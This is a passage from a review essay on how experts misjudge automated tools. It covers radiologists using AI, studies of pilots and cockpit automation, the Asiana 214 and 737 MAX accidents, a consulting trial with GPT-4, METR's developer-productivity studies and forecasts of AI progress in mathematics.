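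People with low ability gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, an improvement of one standard deviation in calibration increased the benefit by about 20%. The people who gained the most were bad at the task and knew it. Less able people tended to be worse calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain did not realise how much they needed help.

Martin (2026), one of the co-authors, repeated the analysis with all 227 radiologists in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and reports a similar pattern. Across 15 kinds of finding, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Among radiologists who were equally accurate alone, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more from using the AI. Among those who were equally well calibrated, radiologists whose accuracy alone was one standard deviation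 lower gained 0.69 points more.

When Martin left calibration out, the association with accuracy was half as large and no longer statistically significant. This may be why the 2024 analysis found no reliable link. Weaker radiologists had more room to improve but were apparently also worse calibrated, and the two tendencies partly cancelled out.

These effects are small; a gain of 0.49 points is about one extra correct judgement in 200. The association with calibration became too weak to distinguish from chance in several of Martin's checks, including one that used a different measure of calibration. The data do not show that teaching radiologists how accurate they are would help them use AI, because better-calibrated radiologists may differ in other ways.

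### What counts as an expert

Across medicine, the evidence on whether experts gain less from AI is mixed. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, nine studies found similar gains for experts and non-experts, and most of the rest found larger gains for non-experts. Of the five studies that measured attitudes, four found that experts trusted AI less or thought it less helpful, and the fifth found no relationship between expertise and attitudes.

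These counts are hard to interpret because the studies defined "expert" differently. Most used years of experience or level of training, but with different cutoffs. A doctor halfway through specialist training could count as an expert in a study that also recruited medical students, but as a non-expert in one that recruited senior consultants. The definitions also varied in the experiments with wrong advice, where Leroy and colleagues counted anyone who had finished training as experienced.

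If a study's experts are only slightly better than its non-experts, it is likely to find that both gain about equally, even if skill matters a great deal. Some of the nine studies that found similar gains may have had this problem, and others may have had too few participants to detect a difference. A simple count gives these studies the same weight as large ones with a wide range of skill. Years of experience can also be a poor guide to skill. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were all qualified, yet their accuracy varied widely, and sorting them by measured accuracy instead of seniority could put many of them in a different group.

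## Aviation: simulator studies and accident investigations

Airline pilots are easier to classify by experience than the doctors in these experiments. They log their flying hours and must qualify separately on each type of aircraft, so researchers can distinguish long experience of flying from long experience with one aircraft's automation. Pilots also train heavily, and their automation rarely fails. When it does, recorders preserve what the aircraft did and what the crew said. These conditions made the cockpit a natural place to start studying how experts misjudge automation.

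### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial control rooms, but its argument applies equally to cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator must watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, but automation removes the practice that both jobs require.

Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator may become inexperienced after a long period of monitoring. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal running. They also start without an up-to-date picture of the plant, and if they have to step in at once, they have no time to form one. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

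Automation is also hard to monitor. According to the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Better automation makes this worse because failures become rarer, as the Flight Safety Foundation (1989) pointed out about flight computers. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Companies install these systems because the systems make better decisions than operators, then ask the operators to check those decisions. Operators can't redo the calculations in time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

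Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training. If the argument is right, people who rely on a tool can gradually lose the domain expertise they need to notice its errors, and so catch a smaller share of them.

Casner (2014) tested the skills of sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying the level of automation and introducing failures, as Inside Science describes. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This suggests that Bainbridge's worry applies less to manual control than to thinking, which matters more for judging a tool.

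### False warnings and silent failures

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots on simulated flights. The automation sometimes gave a false cue and sometimes failed without any system flagging it. One false cue was a message reporting an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

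The error was to act on the message without checking the other indicators. Checking takes little time, and a pilot who does it can avoid both ignoring a real fire and shutting down a healthy engine. Without that check, shutting down the engine could still be the better choice. If ignoring a real fire is 50 times as harmful as shutting down a healthy engine, shutting down is better whenever the chance of a fire is above about 2%.

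When the pilots later described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This could make it harder to learn from experience, because a pilot who remembers other signs of fire would count the false warning as correct and trust the system more. Expertise might contribute to the false memory, since someone who knows what normally accompanies a fire warning can fill in the missing details. That is speculation, because the experiment did not compare pilots with novices.

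Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this relationship after seeing the results, and the pilots who felt accountable may have been more careful to begin with.

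Skitka's experiment with students tested whether automation makes people miss problems it doesn't flag. Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without one missed only 3% of the same events. So the events were not hard to see, and having the aid made people less likely to look.

### Gaps that pilots did not know they had

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) examined how well pilots understood the flight management system, a computer that can plan and fly most of a route. The system has many modes, which determine what it controls and which targets it follows. It can change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude.

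Sarter and Woods surveyed 135 pilots of the Boeing 737-300, who had flown it for 944 hours on average. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Only about 15% of the pilots who received the survey replied, and those who had had trouble with the automation may have been more likely to reply.

The pilots also described what had surprised them. In one case, the aircraft reached the point where the system should have started its descent, but it stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. Air traffic control had earlier told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and they had not updated the cruising altitude in the computer. When they started down, the system flew the descent at 6,000 feet per minute to catch up. As skilled pilots, they would recognize that the speed was wrong,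 but they needed to know how the system worked to understand why.

Twenty pilots then flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen were experienced on the 737-300 or similar aircraft, and six were about to finish their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a landing approach, but they had more difficulty with unusual events.

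Before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked the 20 pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power automatically. Below 64 knots, it would push the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnected it. Only six of the 20 pilots were newcomers, so at least ten of those who left out this step were experienced. Three pilots remembered it when asked directly, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand, so some of the 16 might have succeeded in a real takeoff.

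Later in the flight, the researchers switched off the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

Experience did help with some tasks. The table shows how many pilots in each group had difficulty.

| Difficulty | New to the aircraft (6 pilots) | Experienced (14 pilots) |
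|---|---|---|
| Using the computer to follow a set bearing away from a beacon | 6 | 7 |
| Predicting what the system does if the climb is too steep | 6 | 5 |
| Programming a descent partway through the cruise | 5 | 0 |
| Forgetting to switch on a mode after entering new targets | 5 | 2 |

Sarter and Woods found no other major differences in how the groups handled the tasks. Pilots seem to learn the parts of the system they use often, but learn little about situations they rarely meet. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning would predict this.

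Experience appears to raise pilots' confidence. In the survey, 67% of pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft disagreed that the aircraft had modes they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours. Sarter and Woods concluded from the simulator results that pilots, particularly experienced ones, were overconfident about the system. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The evidence is indirect because different pilots answered the survey and flew the simulator, and the researchers did not ask anyone to predict how they would perform.

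They offer a plausible explanation, however. Pilots can avoid poorly understood modes by sticking to a few familiar ones. Situations that would expose a gap in their knowledge are rare, and the displays give little feedback about what the system is doing. Pilots can also fail to use what they know. Three of the 20 pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but did not apply this to the abandoned takeoff, much as Gick and Holyoak's students failed to use the story about the general.

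### How attention is divided

Pilots can miss failures because of divided attention as well as poor knowledge. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency, which means checking automation too little and missing its failures as a result. They found that it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automation for their attention. Experts and novices were both prone to it, and practice alone did not remove it. The same was true of automation bias, which they also explained partly by attention.

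This helps explain why expertise offers limited protection. An expert might recognise a failure immediately but never look at the display that shows it, and more domain knowledge would not help then. Training that exposes people to a tool's failures may help more, because it gives them a reason to look.

Some neglect is sensible, because a pilot who checked a very reliable system every few seconds would have less time for the radio, the weather and other aircraft. Whether a pilot is checking too little depends on how often the system fails, how serious a failure would be and what else needs attention. Simulator experiments cannot show whether pilots check too little because, like the medical experiments, they make failures unusually common.

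Pilots can miss failures because they scan poorly or because they don't know what to expect of the automation, and researchers designed an eye-tracking study to distinguish these causes. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an hour-long simulated flight, then took a test of their understanding of the automation (Mumaw, 2000). Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found support for both explanations. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the labels showing which mode was active. They often missed automatic mode changes, and sometimes read a label without understanding what it implied.

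### Asiana flight 214

Several accidents in the 1990s had already drawn attention to these problems. In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed on approach to Nagoya, Japan, after the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes it as the airline accident most often cited for making the industry aware of confusion over automation modes. The crash also prompted the US Federal Aviation Administration to review how crews and automation work together. Learmount, reporting on that review for FlightGlobal, noted that pilots often had a poor understanding of what automation does.

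The review also discussed a Boeing 757 that flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Investigators found that the flight computer named navigation points differently from the printed charts. Knowledge of the charts therefore led to an error with the computer, because a pilot could enter a name that looked right and send the aircraft towards the wrong place.

Asiana Airlines flight 214 is the clearest case of a mistaken belief about automation. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, published its report in 2014. The captain at the controls had nearly 10,000 flying hours but fewer than 50 on the 777. An instructor with more than 3,000 hours on the 777 was supervising.

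The weather was clear, and the crew were landing by eye because the runway's glideslope was out of service. They were too high, and at about 1,600 feet the captain selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. But the crew had already set the altitude target to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the automation began to climb towards it.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this put the autothrottle into a state labelled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed. The captain believed the autothrottle would add power if the aircraft became too slow, as it would have in many other modes.

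None of the crew noticed the change to HOLD. The target speed for the landing was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103. The crew did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late to climb away.

The pilots did not need to understand the autothrottle to see that they were too slow. Their displays showed their speed, and watching it is among the most basic skills in flying. The mistaken belief was dangerous because it gave the captain a reason to think that the automation was controlling speed. The instructor similarly told investigators that he had assumed the autothrottle was maintaining speed.

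Many hours flying the aircraft would not necessarily have corrected this belief. The autothrottle holds the speed on most approaches, so a pilot can see it work hundreds of times without learning about the exception.

Besides this belief, the NTSB blamed the crew's poor monitoring of speed, which it attributed to expectations, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not described the autothrottle adequately. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use automation as fully as possible, which gave them little practice in flying approaches by hand. Bainbridge had warned 30 years earlier about combining reliance on automation with little manual practice.

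### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in the first 737 MAX crash could not have formed a correct belief about the system that failed, because Boeing had not told them about it or described it in their manuals. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and all 189 people on board died.

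Boeing's most important misjudgement in this case was to assume that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail as a familiar fault and quickly follow the standard procedure for it. In a 2019 report, the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off, which real crews had to deal with at the same time. Like the experts in Hinds's study who underestimated how long beginners would take, Boeing's engineers knew their own subject but misjudged how others would cope with it.

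Domain expertise could still protect a crew. The day before the crash, different pilots met the same fault on the same aircraft. They did not know that MCAS existed, but they recognised what the aircraft was doing, so they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

Pilots' ignorance of MCAS cannot alone explain both accidents. When Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, Boeing had already sent airlines a bulletin about the fault and the procedure to follow. The crew switched off the motor that adjusts the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust it by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

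### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports describe in detail how reliance on automation went wrong, but they do not record how often it was justified. Suppose pilots trust the autothrottle to hold their speed on a million approaches, and it fails on 100. The pilots notice in time on 99 of those and crash on one. Investigators will write a long report about the crash, but probably little about the 99 failures the pilots caught and nothing about the 999,900 approaches on which the autothrottle worked.

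Pilots can report lesser incidents to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which *Lessons Lost* describes as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. This fills part of the gap, but pilots report only what they notice and choose to describe, so a crew that never learns it misunderstood a mode will not report the mistake. Sarter and Woods also point out that the system's data cover only incidents serious enough to threaten safety.

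Safety specialists tend to treat differences in how people work as a source of error, which they try to control with training, procedures and more automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that these remedies would rarely work unless people adapted them to the situation. The Lion Air crew that landed safely made such an adaptation, which became widely known only because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

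Skitka's experiment shows how different results can look when researchers count every event. Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid gave correct directions on 88, failed to announce six and gave false directions on six. The unaided group's score on the last six is inferred here from the other totals.

| | Handled without the aid | Handled with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct directions | 71.9 | 83.0 |
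| 6 events the aid did not announce | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 events with false directions | about 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Across all 100 events, the students did better with the aid than without it, but an investigator who looked only at the 12 events on which it failed would conclude that they were much better off without it. With the aid, the students got about 11 more events right among the 88 on which it worked, and about six fewer among the 12 on which it failed. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would help overall as long as it failed on fewer than about 20% of events.

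That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in an airliner some are worse than others. If mistakes on the 12 events where the aid failed were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as mistakes on the other events, the students would have been better off without the aid, even though they scored higher with it.

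## Workplace trials, surveys and forecasts

Accident investigators mostly study failures, but researchers who run a workplace trial can count every task, including those where the tool helped. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The trial took place in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available.

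### Consultants using GPT-4

Each consultant did a first task without AI and then a main task. The researchers randomly assigned them to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. Unlike the doctors in most medical experiments, the consultants had a stake in how well they did. Supervisors would hear about the top 20% of performers, and the bottom 5% would lose recognition that counted towards their bonuses.

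About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did such tasks well.

The other half of the consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of figures that looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and all the material.

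| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI did more work, did it about 25% faster and earned higher ratings. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that those who scored in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the top half. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, because scores on the first task were a weak guide to scores on the second. A consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second.

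On the brand case, GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, and GPT-4 with the guide lowered it by about 24. The two AI groups combined were 19 points less accurate than the group without AI, which made them about 23% less likely to be right.

Most consultants still found the right brand. If GPT-4 always recommended a wrong one, and nobody who would have been wrong alone got it right with AI, then using GPT-4 led about one in six of the consultants who would otherwise have been right to a wrong answer. Among those who also had the guide, the share was 29%. The guide may have made people more willing to rely on the AI, which matters for training, but if it had no effect, a gap this large between the two AI groups would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

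Graders who did not know the right answer also rated how coherent and persuasive the recommendations were. Wrong answers from consultants with AI scored about 7 out of 10, while right answers from consultants without AI scored about 6. Managers often take a clear argument as a sign that a colleague has understood the problem. If some of their staff use AI and others don't, judging by clarity can lead managers to choose the wrong answer.

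### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary of AI's abilities the jagged frontier. AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard, even within the same project. A consultant who sees it succeed at a hard task therefore can't assume it will manage tasks that people find easier. That inference would work only if AI found the same tasks hard as people do, so people who know their own work well are misled when they judge AI by what they find hard themselves.

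GPT-4's developers gave no guidance on which tasks suited it, so people mostly learned by trial and error. A consultant who had used it successfully for market research and press releases had some reason to expect it to give good advice about brands too.

The fall in accuracy comes from a single case, which the researchers revised several times to make sure it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. The result shows that AI can make professionals worse at familiar work, but not how often it does. The experiment also measured what the consultants did, but the researchers did not ask them how often they expected GPT-4 to be right.

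The trial also provides little evidence about the effect of long experience. The participants were early in their careers, and about half had been at the firm for a year or less. These newer consultants were about 12 percentage points less likely to solve the brand case than the others. That figure combines the groups with and without AI, so the longer-serving consultants may just have been better at the case, not better at resisting GPT-4's wrong answer.

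### Developers who thought AI made them faster

Software developers should find it easier to learn about a tool, because they can run the code it writes to see whether it works. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether developers could judge how AI affected their own speed (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

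The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025. Developers could ignore the AI if they thought it would not help.

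The researchers measured the effect on time as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They adjusted for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result and offered to pay them for accuracy.

| | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
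| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They needed 119, but afterwards believed they had needed 80.

The developers judged the tasks much better than they judged the tool. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. They also noticed many of the AI's mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to its code. Their expertise helped them reject bad code but did not give them an accurate idea of how much the tool was slowing them down.

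The developers' overall impression was that they had worked faster. They could have corrected it from their own records, since the measured slowdown comes from the times they reported after each task.

A single developer would have struggled to notice that AI was slowing them down. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer had to compare different tasks. Across all 246 tasks, the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time with AI. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, which would make the interval roughly four times as wide, too wide to rule out the 20% saving they believed in. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time.

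The machine-learning experts knew more than most people about how such models work, but their forecast was almost the same as the economists'. Both groups may have relied on earlier experiments, two of which had found that developers worked 21% and 56% faster with AI. Those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server from scratch. The forecasts might have been reasonable for that kind of work, but these developers were changing code they knew well, in projects averaging more than a million lines.

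That familiarity probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers lost more time on tasks they knew better, and they reported that the AI lacked background knowledge they had built up over years. Becker and colleagues therefore warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The trial measured beliefs about speed, not reliability. The two are related, since correcting an unreliable tool's errors can slow people down. But a developer could know exactly how often the AI's code was wrong and still underestimate how long it took to check and repair.

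### The follow-up and the survey

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Tools | Effect of AI on time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
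| 47 new developers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data a poor guide to the true effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

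An experiment can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight ordinary ones, each of which takes 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 18.4 hours with it, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the measured saving will be 10%.

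METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. The slowdown found in 2025 no longer describes the effect of current tools. The trial is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about what a tool does for them, because it compared developers' beliefs with the effect of the tools they were using at the time.

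In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. METR (2026) asked them how much AI had increased both the speed of their work and its value. The two can differ, because someone might use AI to build a data display quickly but get little use out of it. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

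Nobody measured the respondents' work, so these figures describe beliefs. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who liked AI may have been more likely to reply.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more accurate because they knew that developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated the benefit. METR leans weakly towards this explanation. But the staff may instead have given that result too much weight, in which case knowing about a tool's past record made them underestimate its successor. Or AI may have improved their work less.

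### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

Experts' expectations of AI are easier to test in mathematics, because people can check whether a model has solved a problem. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to predict developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

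AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three standard tests, one of them in mathematics. Across all four outcomes, the specialists gave an average chance of 25% and the superforecasters 10%.

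Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of a mistake than one, but they are not independent, because faster general progress in AI would cause all of them. The forecasters expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

The specialists did better than the superforecasters on these four outcomes, so knowing about AI seems to have helped a little. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

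Forecasts about unsolved problems were even further off. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The survey's examples were the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

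In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians verified it by computer the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion.

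In August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters on a Forecasting Research Institute panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one (LEAP, 2025). The median for 2030 was about 20% in both groups, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the experts' median for 2040 as 60%.

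A rule in the question makes these forecasts look worse than they were. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, noticed the rule and put the chance for 2027 at 2%. He will probably be right about 2027, even though the proofs arrived in 2026. The rule may also have lowered forecasts for 2030, but it can't explain the AI researchers' median of 2054.

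Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median. He was wary of assuming that the problems would be hard for AI because they were hard for people. He also gave weight to a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one of them.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd, who writes about AI and joined the same panel, has examined his own mistakes. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

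He thinks he also misread early progress. A rise in a model's test score from 2% to 4% may be an early sign of steady doubling, even though the gain looks trivial. Someone who expects two more points each period will predict a score of 12% five periods after the 2% result, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 64%. Both forecasts fit the early results, so it is hard to tell at that stage which pattern the scores are following.

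Forecasts do not always err this way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions in one survey with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for tests of computer use and cybersecurity, but too high for a software repair test, where forecasters predicted 88% and the best score was 80.9%. The forecasts may have been more accurate because they looked only a year ahead.

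More recent forecasts have sometimes become outdated even faster. METR estimates the length of software tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. This is closer to measuring reliability than most test scores are, because it fixes a success rate and identifies the tasks that meet it. In April 2026, the best model completed tasks that would take an expert about an hour and a half, with 80% success.

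The Forecasting Research Institute then asked its panel what the figure would be by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Most of these forecasters were specialists in AI or in forecasting. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, is more like the radiologist judging a program, because he was judging a tool that works in his own field. He had tested AI models for years. In March 2025, he offered 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Offering those odds makes sense only if he thought the chance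 was below one in four.

After the Olympiad result in July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered, "Obviously not" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, but he allowed that the obstacles might fall soon. By February 2026, he expected to lose his bet (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026), and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months later.

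Litt's expertise helped him explain well how research differs from a contest, and he changed his mind before the most famous results arrived. But it could not help him predict how quickly the next models would close the gap, because that depended on AI development, about which mathematicians have no special knowledge.

### How a sound judgement goes out of date

A correct judgment of a tool can become wrong as the tool improves. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true at the time but no longer is. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition. De Neufville has worked with a company that builds such systems, so he has an interest in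 their success, but the rankings are public.

The consultants' experiment could leave people with an outdated belief in the same way. A consultant who learned in 2023 not to trust GPT-4 with the brand case was right about GPT-4. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that the frontier moves, and that a new model may succeed where the last one failed. The consultant would have to test a 2026 model to find out whether it can solve the case.

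A mistaken belief can also become more accurate by accident. The developers in METR's first trial wrongly expected AI to save them 24% of their time. When ten of them used newer tools, the estimated saving was 18%. The interval around that estimate is wide, but their original belief may have been fairly accurate for the newer tools. If so, it became more accurate because the tools changed, without the developers becoming better judges of AI.

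Experience with an old version of a tool can slow down learning about a new one. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of difficult cases. The expert checks version 1 of a tool on 50 such cases, finds it right on 30 (60%), and sensibly keeps handling difficult cases alone. Version 2 is right on 95% of them, but the expert thinks of it as the same tool and adds its results to the old record.

| Difficult cases checked with version 2 | Average number right | Estimate from both versions | Estimate from version 2 alone |
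|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | none |
| 20 | 19 | 70% | 95% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 83% | 95% |

The combined estimate passes the expert's own 80% only after the expert has checked version 2 on 67 cases. The expert would see the improvement much sooner by starting a new record, though with less certainty. If version 2 were also right on only 80% of cases, it would still get at least 19 of the first 20 right about 7% of the time.

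The expert may never check those 67 cases. Someone who has stopped using a tool for difficult work no longer sees how it handles that work, so nothing prompts them to reconsider. People who rely on a tool too much, by contrast, will come across some of its errors. A developer who gave up on AI after the slowdown of early 2025 would not have seen for themselves that the tools were improving.

Experts can make the opposite mistake if an update makes a tool worse on some kind of case. Suppose version 1 was right on 190 of 200 ordinary scans, and version 2 is right on only 70% of scans from a new machine. After 20 scans from that machine, the combined record would average 204 right out of 220, or 93%. A radiologist who relied on that figure would expect one or two errors in the next 20 scans from the new machine, but there would be six on average.

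## Records of tools in everyday use

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the tool and the cases. In ordinary work, professionals or their employers choose the tools, often starting from a published accuracy figure.

### A hospital's trials of five AI tools

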